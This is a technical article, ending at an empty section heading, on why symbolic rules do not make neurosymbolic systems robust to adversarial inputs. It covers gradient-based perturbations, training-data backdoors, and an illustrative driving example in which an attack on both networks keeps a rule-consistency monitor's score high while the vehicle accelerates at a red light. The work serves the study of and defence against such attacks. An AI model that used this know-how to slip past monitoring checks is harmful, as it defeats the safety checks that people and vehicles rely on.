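# Why symbolic reasoning does not by itself make neurosymbolic systems robust to adversarial inputs

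## How neural perception and symbolic rules are combined, and what an attacker can change

A neurosymbolic system has a neural network that turns raw input, such as an image or a text, into symbols, and a set of explicit rules that reasons over those symbols or constrains what the network may output. Neural networks learn well from images and sound, but people find it hard to see how they arrive at an answer. A person can read every step of a logic program, but the program accepts only structured input. Researchers combine the two to build systems that need fewer training examples, that people can inspect, and whose answers are consistent with known facts about the task.

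Many researchers also expect the combination to be more robust, meaning that it should still answer correctly when the input is damaged or misleading. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* that robustness has become one of the main arguments for the approach, and that the supporting studies mostly concern noise and natural shifts in the data. Attackers are a different problem because they search for the change that does the most harm. How much rules can help against them depends first on where the rules sit in the system and which parts the attacker can reach.

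### Adding two handwritten digits

The field's standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). The system takes two images of handwritten digits and outputs the sum of the digits. A neural network takes one image at a time and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and a rule then adds the digits. A symbol that passes from the network to the rules, such as "the first digit is 3", is called a concept. The rules and the procedure that applies them are called the symbolic layer.

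Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, describe such systems in two steps. The network computes P(c|x), the probability of each combination of concepts c given the input x. The symbolic layer then computes the probability of an output y given c and the rules. Where the rules leave nothing to chance, as in arithmetic, this second probability is always 1 or 0, and the whole system computes

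P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) · 1[rules and c give y]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the rules, applied to c, yield y, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to the answer y.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3, 0.2 of being an 8 and 0.1 of being a 5. It gives the second image a probability of 0.6 of being a 5, 0.3 of being a 6 and 0.1 of being a 0. The network classifies the images separately, so the probability of a pair of digits is the product of their individual probabilities.

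| | second is 5 (0.6) | second is 6 (0.3) | second is 0 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first is 3 (0.7) | sum 8: 0.42 | sum 9: 0.21 | sum 3: 0.07 |
| first is 8 (0.2) | sum 13: 0.12 | sum 14: 0.06 | sum 8: 0.02 |
| first is 5 (0.1) | sum 10: 0.06 | sum 11: 0.03 | sum 5: 0.01 |

Two pairs add up to 8, so P(8|x) = 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44. The next most likely sum is 9, with probability 0.21, so the system answers 8. The images enter this calculation only through the digit probabilities, so the network's errors cannot be checked against the pixels during the addition.

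The purely neural model that Manhaeve and colleagues used for comparison on the same task takes both images together and classifies them directly as one of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, without first predicting each digit.

### Where the rules sit

In digit addition, the rules themselves produce the answer, and DeepProbLog is the best-known system that works this way. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. To answer a query such as "is the sum 8?", DeepProbLog first finds every rule instance relevant to the query, running the network on the images as needed. It then rewrites these instances as a logical formula and compiles the formula into a circuit that multiplies at every "and" and adds at every "or". The circuit's output is the exact probability that the answer is yes, which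 is 0.44 in the example.

Training uses the same circuit. Each training example consists of two images and their sum, with no label for either digit. The error in the predicted sum passes back through the circuit to the network, which adjusts until its digits produce the right sums. The network may reach the right sums with digits that don't mean what the rules assume, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that the trained network can be reused in other programs, such as one that adds multi-digit numbers. When the system is in use, the rules run on every query, because the network produces only digit probabilities and the system needs the rules to turn them into an answer.

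Exact calculation takes much more computation as images are added, since two images allow 100 pairs of digits but five allow 100,000 combinations. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a language that can reduce this computation. It is built on Datalog, a logic language close to database queries. The programmer writes if-then rules over facts tagged with probabilities, and chooses how the program combines the tags. A common choice is to keep only the k most likely proofs, or ways of deriving each answer. With k = 1, the default, the sum 8 keeps the proof "3 and 5" and loses "8 and 0", so its probability is 0.42 instead of 0.44. A cruder choice takes the smaller tag at every "and" and the larger at every "or". This gives 0.6 for the sum 8, which Li and colleagues would not call a true probability. Scallop's rules, like DeepProbLog's, run at every prediction.

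Rules can also filter the output of a network that already gives a complete answer. For example, a network might take the same two images and output labels for the first digit, the second digit and the sum together. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to 3 for the first digit, 0.7 to 5 and 0.3 to 6 for the second, and 0.6 to 9 and 0.4 to 8 for the sum. The most probable labels for each are 3, 5 and 9, which are inconsistent because 3 + 5 is 8.

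Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, prevent this with a final layer that computes

P(y|x) = q(y|x) · 1[y obeys the rules] / Z(x)

Here q is the network's own probability for the full output y, and Z is the total probability of all outputs that obey the rules. In the example, only two outputs do. The output 3, 5, 8 has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and 3, 6, 9 has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so Z = 0.46. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.39, and the system outputs 3, 5, 8. This operation, called conditioning on a rule, removes the outputs that break the rule and rescales the rest. A related method, repair, changes an output that breaks the rules into one that obeys them. Both methods act while the system is in use, so its outputs always obey the rules. But 3, 5, 8 and 3, 6, 9 both obey the rule of addition,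 so the choice between them depended on the network's probabilities.

A weaker arrangement uses the rules only during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = existing loss + w · semantic loss

The weight w sets how much the rules count. The semantic loss is, up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's output satisfies the rules. For the three-label network that probability is again 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. The loss falls to zero once the network puts all its probability on outputs that satisfy the rules, even if those outputs are wrong. The network therefore still needs ordinary labels to learn which of them is right.

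The penalty applies only during training. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs. A system with the filtering layer chooses the most probable output after conditioning, while a system trained with the penalty chooses the network's most probable output without conditioning. If the three-label network kept its invented numbers after training with the penalty, it would answer 3, 5, 9. A well-trained network will make such errors less often, but nothing in the deployed system prevents them.

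In the newest of the four arrangements, the neural part is a language model and the input is text. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the model translates a problem into a formal language, a logic solver derives the answer by fixed and exact procedures, and a final step puts the answer back into ordinary language. Given "the first digit is 3, the second is 5, what is their sum?", the model would write two facts and a query, and the solver would return 8. If the model wrote 6 for the second digit, the solver would return 9, although its reasoning would be equally sound. Pan and colleagues therefore guarantee faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct.

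Here the symbolic part acts on every question, but it works from the model's translation, which may contain mistakes. Some mistakes stop the solver from running, and its error messages then help the model to try again. Others cause no error. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a translation may use *like* in one place and *likes* in another, which a solver treats as two unrelated relations. A translation may also include a premise that the text never contained. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "greater than" that becomes a "less than" in translation without changing the solver's verdict, so checking only the verdict would not reveal the mistake.

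### What the attacker controls

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stages that matter most for neurosymbolic systems are training, when the attacker alters the data, and deployment, when the attacker alters an input.

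An adversarial input is an input that someone has changed on purpose to make the system err. The change is usually so small that a person would still read the image correctly. The attack is meaningful only if the system was right about the original image. The attacker adds a change δ to the original image x and submits x + δ, where the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε, the perturbation budget. Size is often measured by the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) uses a budget of 0.03 for handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

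Suppose the attacker uses the budget to alter the second image so that the network now assigns probability 0.3 to 5 and 0.6 to 6, the reverse of before. The probability of the sum 8 drops to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23. The probability of 9 rises to 0.42, so the system answers 9.

An attacker can find such a change most easily with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the model's error responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it, and repeats this many times. Richards and colleagues extend white-box access to the symbolic part. This matters for systems like DeepProbLog and Scallop, whose designers made the rules differentiable so that an error in the sum could train the digit network.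 An attacker can likewise compute gradients from a desired sum back through the rules and the network to the pixels.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, in this case any sum other than 8. A targeted attack must cause one chosen wrong output, such as 13, which is generally harder because most errors produce some other sum.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. Corallo and colleagues model the attacker as a dishonest data supplier who neither knows the model nor controls the training run. The supplier adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some of the training images and changes their labels. If every marked pair of images is labelled 13, training pushes the network towards digits that add up to 13 whenever the patch is present. The system should still work normally on unmarked images, so ordinary tests miss the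 backdoor. In the untargeted version, the supplier gives each sum a different wrong label according to a fixed table. This attack aims for a specific error rather than any error, which matters when comparing attack success rates between studies.

All of these attacks assume that the attacker cannot edit the rules and that the symbolic layer applies them exactly. Real systems can also be attacked in other places. Parmar, as summarised by Corallo and colleagues, counts the stored knowledge and the reasoning procedure among the parts open to attack, and an attacker who could rewrite the addition rule would not need to alter an image. The assumption also covers less when a language model provides the input to a solver, because the model may write the rules as well as the facts, and altered text can change both. The solver and any rules the operator supplied separately still stay fixed.

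## Why valid reasoning does not make the conclusion true

In digit addition the rules are correct and the inference is exact, and the attacker can change neither. The argument that the answers are therefore safe has three premises:

1. The rules are true.
2. The inference is sound, meaning that it derives only what follows from the rules and the concepts it receives.
3. The concepts it receives are true.

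The answer is true if the rules are true, the inference is valid, and the concepts the neural network extracts from the input are true. But the people who write the rules and build the solver can vouch only for the rules and the inference. Whether the concepts are true depends on the network and on the input, which the attacker controls.

Corallo and colleagues give an example of a backdoor in a version of digit addition that takes one image and one plain number. If the image shows a 5 and the number is 8, the answer should be 13. But if the trigger makes the network read the 5 as a 7, the program answers 15. Checking the program line by line would reveal no error, because it correctly adds 7 and 8.

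An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* uses toasters as an example: if all toasters are golden, and everything golden is a time machine, then all toasters are time machines. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. But validity does not make the premises true, so it does not by itself make the conclusion true.

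Logicians use the word "sound" in two ways. A single argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so the toaster argument is unsound. A logical system is sound if every conclusion that one can derive in it follows from the premises. A sound solver can therefore produce an unsound argument if it starts from a false premise. Soundness of inference, the second premise above, is a property of the solver and not of any single argument.

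Even when a system reasons with probabilities, exact inference guarantees only that the output probabilities follow from the concept probabilities, not that either set matches what the image shows.

However, a false concept does not always lead to a false answer. If a network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the sum is still 8. An attacker has to find a false concept that changes the answer, and how easy that is depends on the rules.

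### A rule for braking

Manginas and colleagues use a driving example in which two neural networks receive the same dashcam image. An object detector gives the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front. An action selector gives the probabilities of braking and accelerating, which add up to 1. Two rules connect these outputs. The vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it accelerates exactly when it does not brake.

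The rules do not choose the action here. The symbolic layer computes a score, the probability that the outputs of the two networks together satisfy both rules. Braking always satisfies them, with or without a light or a car. Accelerating satisfies them only if there is neither. The score is therefore

score = brake + accelerate · (1 − red) · (1 − car)

where each word stands for the probability that a network assigns to it. Because accelerate = 1 − brake, the same score is also

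score = 1 − accelerate · P(red light or car in front)

with P(red light or car in front) = 1 − (1 − red) · (1 − car). Written this way, the formula makes it easier to see what the check can detect. The score is low only when the networks give a high probability both to accelerating and to a reason for braking. An attacker who wants the vehicle to accelerate can keep the score high by making the reason disappear from the detector's output.

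The example scene has a real red light and a real car ahead. The probabilities in this table are illustrative and do not come from the paper's experiments.

| | Red light | Car in front | Brake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Attack changes the action selector only | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attack changes both networks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

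If the attack changes only the action selector, the vehicle accelerates towards a light that the detector has found. The score drops sharply, so a monitor that tracks it could trigger an emergency stop. If the attack changes both networks, the vehicle still accelerates towards the light, but the score stays almost as high as before. To keep the score high, the attack has to hide the car as well as the light, because the car alone is a reason to brake. With the car still at 0.90, the score would be 0.14.

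The score can even rise as perception gets worse. Suppose the attack hides the light and the car, but the action selector still assigns 0.95 to braking. The score rises from 0.95 to more than 0.99, although the detector is now wrong about both objects.

Fooling both networks is harder than fooling one, because a single change to the image has to push three probabilities in the wrong direction, which may take a larger perturbation. But both networks receive the same pixels, so the attacker needs access to only one input. Manginas and colleagues join the networks and the rules into one differentiable graph to prove bounds on the score. A white-box attacker could use the same graph to search for pixel changes that raise the probability of accelerating while keeping the score high. The two networks probably also rely on some of the same parts of the image, because they learned from the same dashcam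 frames, in which the vehicle stood still at red lights and behind stopped cars. A change that makes one network miss a red light may well make the other miss it too.

This affects what "robust" means in the driving experiment, where an image counts as robust if the score stays above 0.5 under every perturbation within the budget. Manginas and colleagues selected frames in which the vehicle's behaviour already satisfied the rules and asked whether a perturbation could make the networks' outputs violate them. The score is the right measure for that question, but it does not show whether the vehicle would still brake at the light, since the score could in principle stay above 0.5 while the action changes from braking to accelerating.

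### Sound, consistent, correct and robust

Someone who says that a neurosymbolic system "reasons correctly" may mean any of four things. The first is that its inference is sound, which is a property of the symbolic layer and does not depend on the input. The second is that its output is consistent, meaning that it agrees with the rules. The third is that its output is correct, meaning that it agrees with the world. The fourth is that the whole system is robust on a particular input, such as an image, meaning that its decision is correct and stays correct under every change the attacker is allowed to make.

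The braking example shows how a system can have each property without the next. When the attack changes only the action selector, the inference is sound because 0.05 is the score that follows from the networks' outputs. But those outputs are inconsistent because they combine a red light with accelerating. People easily miss the difference between soundness and consistency because in systems like DeepProbLog, the rules produce the answer, so sound inference cannot give an answer that breaks them. A system can have one property without the other when the rules only score an output or serve only as a penalty during training.

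When the attack changes both networks, the outputs are consistent. They describe a clear road and a vehicle that accelerates, which both rules allow. The action is incorrect all the same, because the road is not clear. Adding better rules over the same concepts would not solve this. Suppose an attacked image x + δ and an honest photograph x′ of an empty road lead to the same concept probabilities. Then any function f of those probabilities gives the same result for both images:

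if P(c | x + δ) = P(c | x′), then f(P(c | x + δ)) = f(P(c | x′))

A rule that stopped the vehicle on the attacked image would also stop it on the empty road. To tell the two apart, the system needs evidence about the scene beyond these concepts.

Without an attack, the vehicle correctly brakes at the light. That decision is not robust if the change that fools both networks fits within the budget. Accuracy on ordinary images measures only correctness. In the driving experiment, the detector and the action selector reached 97.2% and 96.3% accuracy on unaltered test frames, but those figures don't measure how small a change could flip a decision.

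The definition of robustness starts from a correct decision because a decision can be wrong and still never change. For example, a vehicle that brakes on every image never goes anywhere, yet its decision is perfectly stable. It is also consistent with the rules, which sometimes require braking and never forbid it, so its score is exactly 1 whatever the attacker does.

### The case for robustness by design

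Richards and colleagues found many claims that neurosymbolic systems are trustworthy, but no full empirical study of those claims. The claims still rest on serious arguments, the best of which do not confuse consistency with correctness.

One argument for robustness is that a system that enforces its rules will never give an answer that breaks them, however badly an attacker has misled its network. An ordinary network has no strict prohibition on any of its possible outputs. The rules contain no learned weights, and changing pixels does not alter them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A neural safeguard, such as a second model that looks for malicious instructions, makes a harmful action less likely, but the paper argues that only a symbolic check can guarantee that an agent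 never violates a given requirement.

That guarantee is very useful when the rule tests something that software can read directly. If a rule blocks every payment above 1,000 euros, the program takes the amount from the payment request itself, so the premise about true concepts holds without a neural network. A rule that blocks payments the customer did not ask for is just as strict, but a person or a program must judge what the customer asked for. If a language model makes that judgement, an attacker can try to mislead it, so the rule then gives much less protection. With perturbed images, the rules protect against an attacker who wants an answer they forbid, but the attacker may be content with an answer they allow.

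Another argument is that explicit concepts let people inspect the system. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes human-readable symbols as a common language between people and the machine. The three-premise argument supports this view. If the conclusion is false while the rules are true and the inference is sound, at least one concept must be false, and an investigator can go through the list of concepts to find it. A purely neural system has no such list. But the investigator first has to know that the conclusion is false, or compare the concepts with the scene. A passenger who sees a red light through the windscreen can tell at once that "no red light" on the display is wrong, but someone who sees only the display can't.

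Readable names also do not ensure that the network uses concepts with the meanings they have in the rules. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists safety and interpretability among the field's opportunities, and identifies aligning meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges.

Inspection can also be automatic. In *NeuroShield*, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026) train a network to classify traffic signs and to predict attributes such as shape and colour. Rules specify which attributes belong to each sign, so a stop sign must be red and octagonal. They write that the symbolic module "acts as a semantic filter, identifying contradictions". For example, an attack that changes the predicted class from "stop" to another sign may leave the predicted attributes as red and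 octagonal, and this mismatch reveals the attack.

This establishes that rules can expose an attack only if the attack produces a contradiction. In NeuroShield, the class and the attributes all come from the same list of 512 numbers, which the network computes from the image, so a perturbation that alters those numbers can change the class and the attributes together. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report that the rules alone gave no protection against the stronger of two attacks, and that their gains came from combining the rules with training on attacked images.

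Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, offer the most convincing version of the case, because their checks compare evidence from different sensors. They study vehicles that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the attack they consider, the attacker shifts an object in the LiDAR data towards or away from the vehicle, along the camera's line of sight. The shifted object still covers almost the same part of the camera's picture, so a conventional system, which compares the outlines of objects in the picture, finds nothing wrong. Hallyburton and Pajic calculate that an attacker can move an object by more than 40 metres while the two outlines still overlap by more than 90%.

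They also argue that making the neural network more resistant to small changes would not help. Networks for LiDAR data recognise a car by the pattern of its points wherever the car stands, so a copied or shifted pattern looks like a normal car in another place. The object's relation to its surroundings is wrong, and symbolic methods can express such relations.

The proposed method builds a graph of the scene from each sensor's data, with objects as nodes and relations such as "in front of" as links, and then compares the graphs. For the camera, a large pretrained model infers the relations from visual context. For LiDAR, geometric rules derive them from the measured positions. In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the attack moved the van further away in the LiDAR data. The relation between the van and the truck then differed between the two graphs, so the comparison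 revealed the attack, which the conventional check had missed.

The scene is one case from a feasibility study, and Hallyburton and Pajic warn that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions. Still, it shows that rules over relations can find contradictions that comparing outlines misses. The camera data in this test were untouched, so one of the two graphs was accurate. Hallyburton and Pajic write that comparing sensors improves security "if attackers cannot consistently compromise all sensors at once". The braking example has only one camera, so an attacker who alters its image affects both networks.

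## How an error in one symbol spreads through the rules

When a network misreads one concept, the system may give one wrong output, several or none. The result depends on which rules use the concept and what other concepts those rules receive. It also depends on whether the rules compute the answer, as in digit addition, or restrict answers the network has already given.

### Errors that pass through, multiply or disappear

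In the simplest case, called pass-through, one wrong concept produces one wrong output. If the digits are 3 and 5 and the network reads the 5 as a 6, the sum is 9 instead of 8. Misreading one digit always changes the sum. The same is true of exclusive or, which checks whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The row 1, 0, 0 gives "yes", but misreading any one of its digits gives "no".

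In some scenes, the rules still give the correct output after an error in one concept, because the other concepts already determine it. Suppose the braking rule from the driving example chooses the action itself. If the network misses the red light but detects the car in front, the vehicle still brakes. But at a red light with no car in front, the same mistake makes the vehicle accelerate.

Fan-out occurs when several rules use the same concept. Suppose one rule forbids driving forward at a red light and another forbids turning left. If the network misses the light, the system wrongly allows both actions. The measured effect depends on how researchers count errors. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) includes a driving task in which 21 concepts determine which of four actions are safe. The researchers count an image as correct only if all four actions are right, so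 one wrong action scores the same as four.

In chaining, a wrong conclusion becomes a premise of the next rule. In column addition of 199 and 1, the last column produces a carry, which produces another in the next column, and the result is 200. If the network misreads the 1 as a 0, there is no carry and the result is 199, which differs from the correct answer in all three digits. Chen and colleagues use rules of this kind to add binary numbers, with each column's carry as an input to the next column.

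The answer 199 is off by only 1, so the error is large if we compare digits but small if we compare amounts. Yes-or-no conclusions in a chain cannot be close to correct in this way. In the driving task, a red light means that the vehicle must stop, and a vehicle that must stop may not go forward. If the system does not conclude that the vehicle must stop, it has no basis for concluding that the vehicle may not go forward.

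In all these cases, the rules leave the correctly read concepts unchanged. A rule that restricts which concepts may occur together does change them.

### How a rule can turn a correct digit into a wrong one

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) is an early description of this problem. Teso studies models in which neural networks assign probabilities to labels and rules exclude some combinations of labels. He accepts the usual arguments for such rules but warns that they can also spread the effect of an adversarial input to labels the attacker did not directly attack.

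In his example, the system has to name the digits in two images, under a rule that they add up to 5. The sum is given here, whereas in the addition task it was the answer. On the original images, the system correctly outputs 1 and 4. The attacker then alters the first image so that the first network classifies it as a 2. Without the rule, the system would output 2 and 4, getting one digit wrong. The rule excludes that pair because 2 + 4 is 6, so the system outputs 2 and 3 instead. Both digits are now wrong, although the attacker did not alter the second image and the second network still scores 4 highest.

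In this path, called repair, a rule changes a correct concept to fit a wrong one. The next table shows when this happens, using illustrative probabilities that are not Teso's. The second network always assigns a probability of 0.8 to 4 and 0.2 to 3, and only the first network's output changes.

| | First is 1 | First is 2 | Answer without the rule | Answer with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
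| Weak attack | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Strong attack | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |

Only the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) obey the rule. Under the strong attack, (1, 4) has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and (2, 3) has 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the system chooses (2, 3). Under the weak attack, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.14, so the system chooses the correct pair, (1, 4). The second network gives 4 four times the probability it gives 3, so the attack succeeds only if it makes the first network give 2 more than four times the probability it gives 1.

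The rule corrects the attacker's error when the attack is weaker than that, but adds a second error when it is stronger. Someone who tests the system only with weak attacks would conclude that the rule helps, which is true only for those attacks. An attacker who knows the rule can keep strengthening the attack on the first network until the answer changes. Some designs avoid the second error by giving no answer when the outputs conflict.

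Teso discusses making every network robust, and then making the whole model robust. In the digit example, protecting every network would be enough. If the first network still gives 1 the highest probability and the second still gives 4 the highest, then 1, 4 is the most likely of all pairs, and it obeys the rule. But protecting only the second network would not keep the second digit correct, because an attacker can change that digit by altering the first image. When a rule links many labels, one weak network may put all the other labels at risk.

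Protecting every network can also be unnecessary, since the rule alone corrects the errors caused by the weak attack. A defence that treats the networks and the rule as one model could allow an error in one network as long as the final pair stays correct.

### A limit on how far the output can move

A later result seems to contradict Teso. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that adding a reasoning component cannot increase the effect of an attack, if one measures the effect in a certain way. A neural probabilistic circuit has two parts. A neural network estimates the probabilities of attributes, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, which is a compact model of how attributes and classes occur together, then gives the probability of each class for each combination of attributes.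 The system computes

P(y|x) = Σ_a P(a|x) · P(y|a)

where a is a combination of attributes and y is a class. This is the same calculation as in digit addition, except that P(y|a) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the circuit learns it from data.

Chen and Zhao measure the effect of an attack with the total variation distance between the probabilities before and after it. For two distributions P and Q, the distance is

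TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

This distance is also the largest change in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common. In the digit-addition attack described earlier, the attack changed the probabilities for the second image from 0.6 for a 5 and 0.3 for a 6 to 0.3 for a 5 and 0.6 for a 6. The distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the attack moved 0.3 of the probability from 5 to 6.

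The theorem concerns the worst perturbation within the budget for each image, averaged over images. It consists of two inequalities:

change in the classes ≤ change in the attribute combinations ≤ sum of the changes in the single attributes

The second inequality relies on an assumption that the attributes are independent of each other once the image is given. The first follows from the way the system combines its two parts. When an attack moves probability from one combination of attributes to another, the circuit divides that probability among the classes in proportions that the attack cannot change. Some of the movements may cancel out within a class, but none can grow. In symbols, with x̃ for the attacked image,

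Σ_y |P(y|x) − P(y|x̃)| ≤ Σ_a |P(a|x) − P(a|x̃)| · Σ_y P(y|a)

The last sum equals 1, because the class probabilities for any given attributes add up to 1. Halving both sides gives the first inequality.

The digit-addition attack reaches this limit. The probability of the sum 8 falls by 0.21 and that of 9 rises by 0.21. The smaller changes are 0.06 each for 13 and 14 and 0.03 each for 10 and 11. Half the total of these changes is 0.3, the same as the change in the digits, so addition has neither enlarged nor reduced the effect. If the system only has to decide whether the sum is at least 8, the probability of "yes" is 0.92 both before and after the attack, because every sum whose probability changed is at least 8.

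Chen and Zhao conclude that the circuit is "free for robustness", which the theorem supports if "free" means that the circuit cannot add to the total change. They contrast the circuit with concept bottleneck models, which predict readable concepts and then usually combine them in a linear layer that can make the whole model less robust. They also write that the robustness of the whole system depends solely on the attribute network, but the theorem shows only that the upper limit does. How close an attack comes to that limit also depends on the rules, as the two questions about the same digits show.

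A system can be unsafe even when the theorem holds. In one of Chen and Zhao's experiments, the system reads five digits in an image and predicts their sum. It was right on 99.40% of unaltered images. They then attacked one digit at a time with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.11. The network misread the attacked digit in nearly every image, and the accuracy of the sum fell below 40%. A variant that combines the same two trained parts differently stayed above 80%. The theorem allows the larger drop because, if an attack can change the network's output almost completely, the theorem's limit lets the final answer change almost completely too.

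An error can also spread before it reaches any rule. In an experiment with German traffic signs, Chen and Zhao attacked one attribute at a time and found that the network also became much worse at recognising the others. They call this attack propagation and attribute it to unintended links that the network learned between attributes. Every diamond-shaped sign in their data was white, for instance, so the network may have used shape to judge colour. The effect appeared even though each attribute had its own small network. Training on attacked images reduced the effect.

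The theorem still holds in this case, because its last term adds up the changes in all the attributes. But the attacker has changed several terms of that sum by aiming at one, so an estimate of the damage based only on the attacked attribute would be too low.

### Why conditioning can enlarge a small change

Teso's result does not contradict Chen and Zhao's, partly because they measure different things. Teso counts wrong labels, while Chen and Zhao use total variation, which treats the pair of digits as a single outcome, so (2, 4) and (2, 3) are equally wrong. In the table above, the strong attack moves 0.80 of the probability without the rule. With the rule, the probability of the correct pair falls from 0.97 to 0.31, so the attack moves only about 0.67, even though the number of wrong digits rises from one to two.

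The other reason is that the theorem requires a fixed map from concepts to outputs. Digit addition has one, since 3 and 5 always give 8, whatever the image looks like. Conditioning on a rule involves no such fixed map, because it divides by Z, the probability that the rule holds. An attack that changes the network's output also changes Z, and therefore how much the system rescales every remaining combination. This rescaling can turn a tiny change in one concept into a large change in the system's output.

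The following limit on that effect is an original derivation, which neither paper contains. Let P and Q be the distributions over concept combinations before and after the attack, and let Z and Z′ be the probabilities that they give to the rule. Then

TV after conditioning ≤ TV(P, Q) / max(Z, Z′)

To prove this, assume that Z is at least as large as Z′. (If it is smaller, exchange P and Q.) Let S be the set of combinations that obey the rule and that become less likely, after conditioning, as a result of the attack. Then

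TV after conditioning = P(S)/Z − Q(S)/Z′ ≤ (P(S) − Q(S))/Z

(P(S) − Q(S))/Z ≤ TV(P, Q)/Z

The first line holds because dividing Q(S) by the smaller number Z′ gives at least as much as dividing it by Z. The second holds because no event's probability can change by more than the total variation distance.

A rule about traffic signs shows how large the effect can be. Let A mean "the sign is octagonal" and B mean "the sign is a stop sign". The rule says that A is true if and only if B is true. Suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, independently of each other. These outputs conflict with the rule because they describe an octagonal sign that is not a stop sign. The attacker then raises P(A) from 0.99 to 0.999 without changing P(B).

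| P(A) | Both true | Both false | Z | Both true, given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.00999 | 0.00099 | 0.01098 | 0.91 |

The attack moves only 0.009 of the probability over the concepts but 0.41 of the probability over the outputs, about 46 times as much. The limit allows a factor of 1/0.0198, or about 50. Without the rule, the attack would have had no visible effect, because the network classifies the sign as octagonal both before and after it, and never as a stop sign. The rule turns the small change in the concepts into a shift in the system's output from complete uncertainty to a confident "stop sign".

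Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, but it increases the odds about tenfold, from 99:1 to 999:1. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) makes a similar point about belief networks, which are probability models used for tasks such as diagnosis. Lowering a probability from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the logarithm of the odds more than raising it from 0.1 to 0.15, although both change the probability by 0.05.

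Ratios therefore describe the effect of conditioning better than differences do. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) uses a distance that compares the probability of each combination before and after a change:

D = ln(largest ratio) − ln(smallest ratio)

Unlike total variation, this distance limits how much any conditional probability can change. Conditioning cannot increase it, because dividing by Z multiplies the probabilities of all the remaining combinations by the same number, which cancels out of the difference. In the traffic-sign example, combinations with A true become about 1.009 times as likely, and combinations with A false become a tenth as likely. D is therefore ln(1.009/0.1), or about 2.31. The odds of "both true" against "both false" rise by a factor of e^D, from 1 to about 10.1.

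Conditioning therefore does not make the attack easier in every sense. Many networks compute a score for a concept and then turn it into a probability with the logistic function. In such a network, moving a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 requires the same change in the score as moving it from 0.50 to 0.91. The greater danger is that tests can miss the move from 0.99 to 0.999. The network would pass a test that accepts any change below 0.01 in a concept's probability, and it would also pass one that only checks whether its preferred label stays the same.

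Conditioning can greatly enlarge the change only if Z is small both before and after the attack. If the rule's probability is at least 0.5 either before or after, conditioning can at most double the change. For the network that labelled two digits and their sum, Z was 0.46, so the factor could not exceed about 2.2. Software can also check for a very low Z as a warning sign, like a low score in the braking example.

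### Random errors and chosen errors

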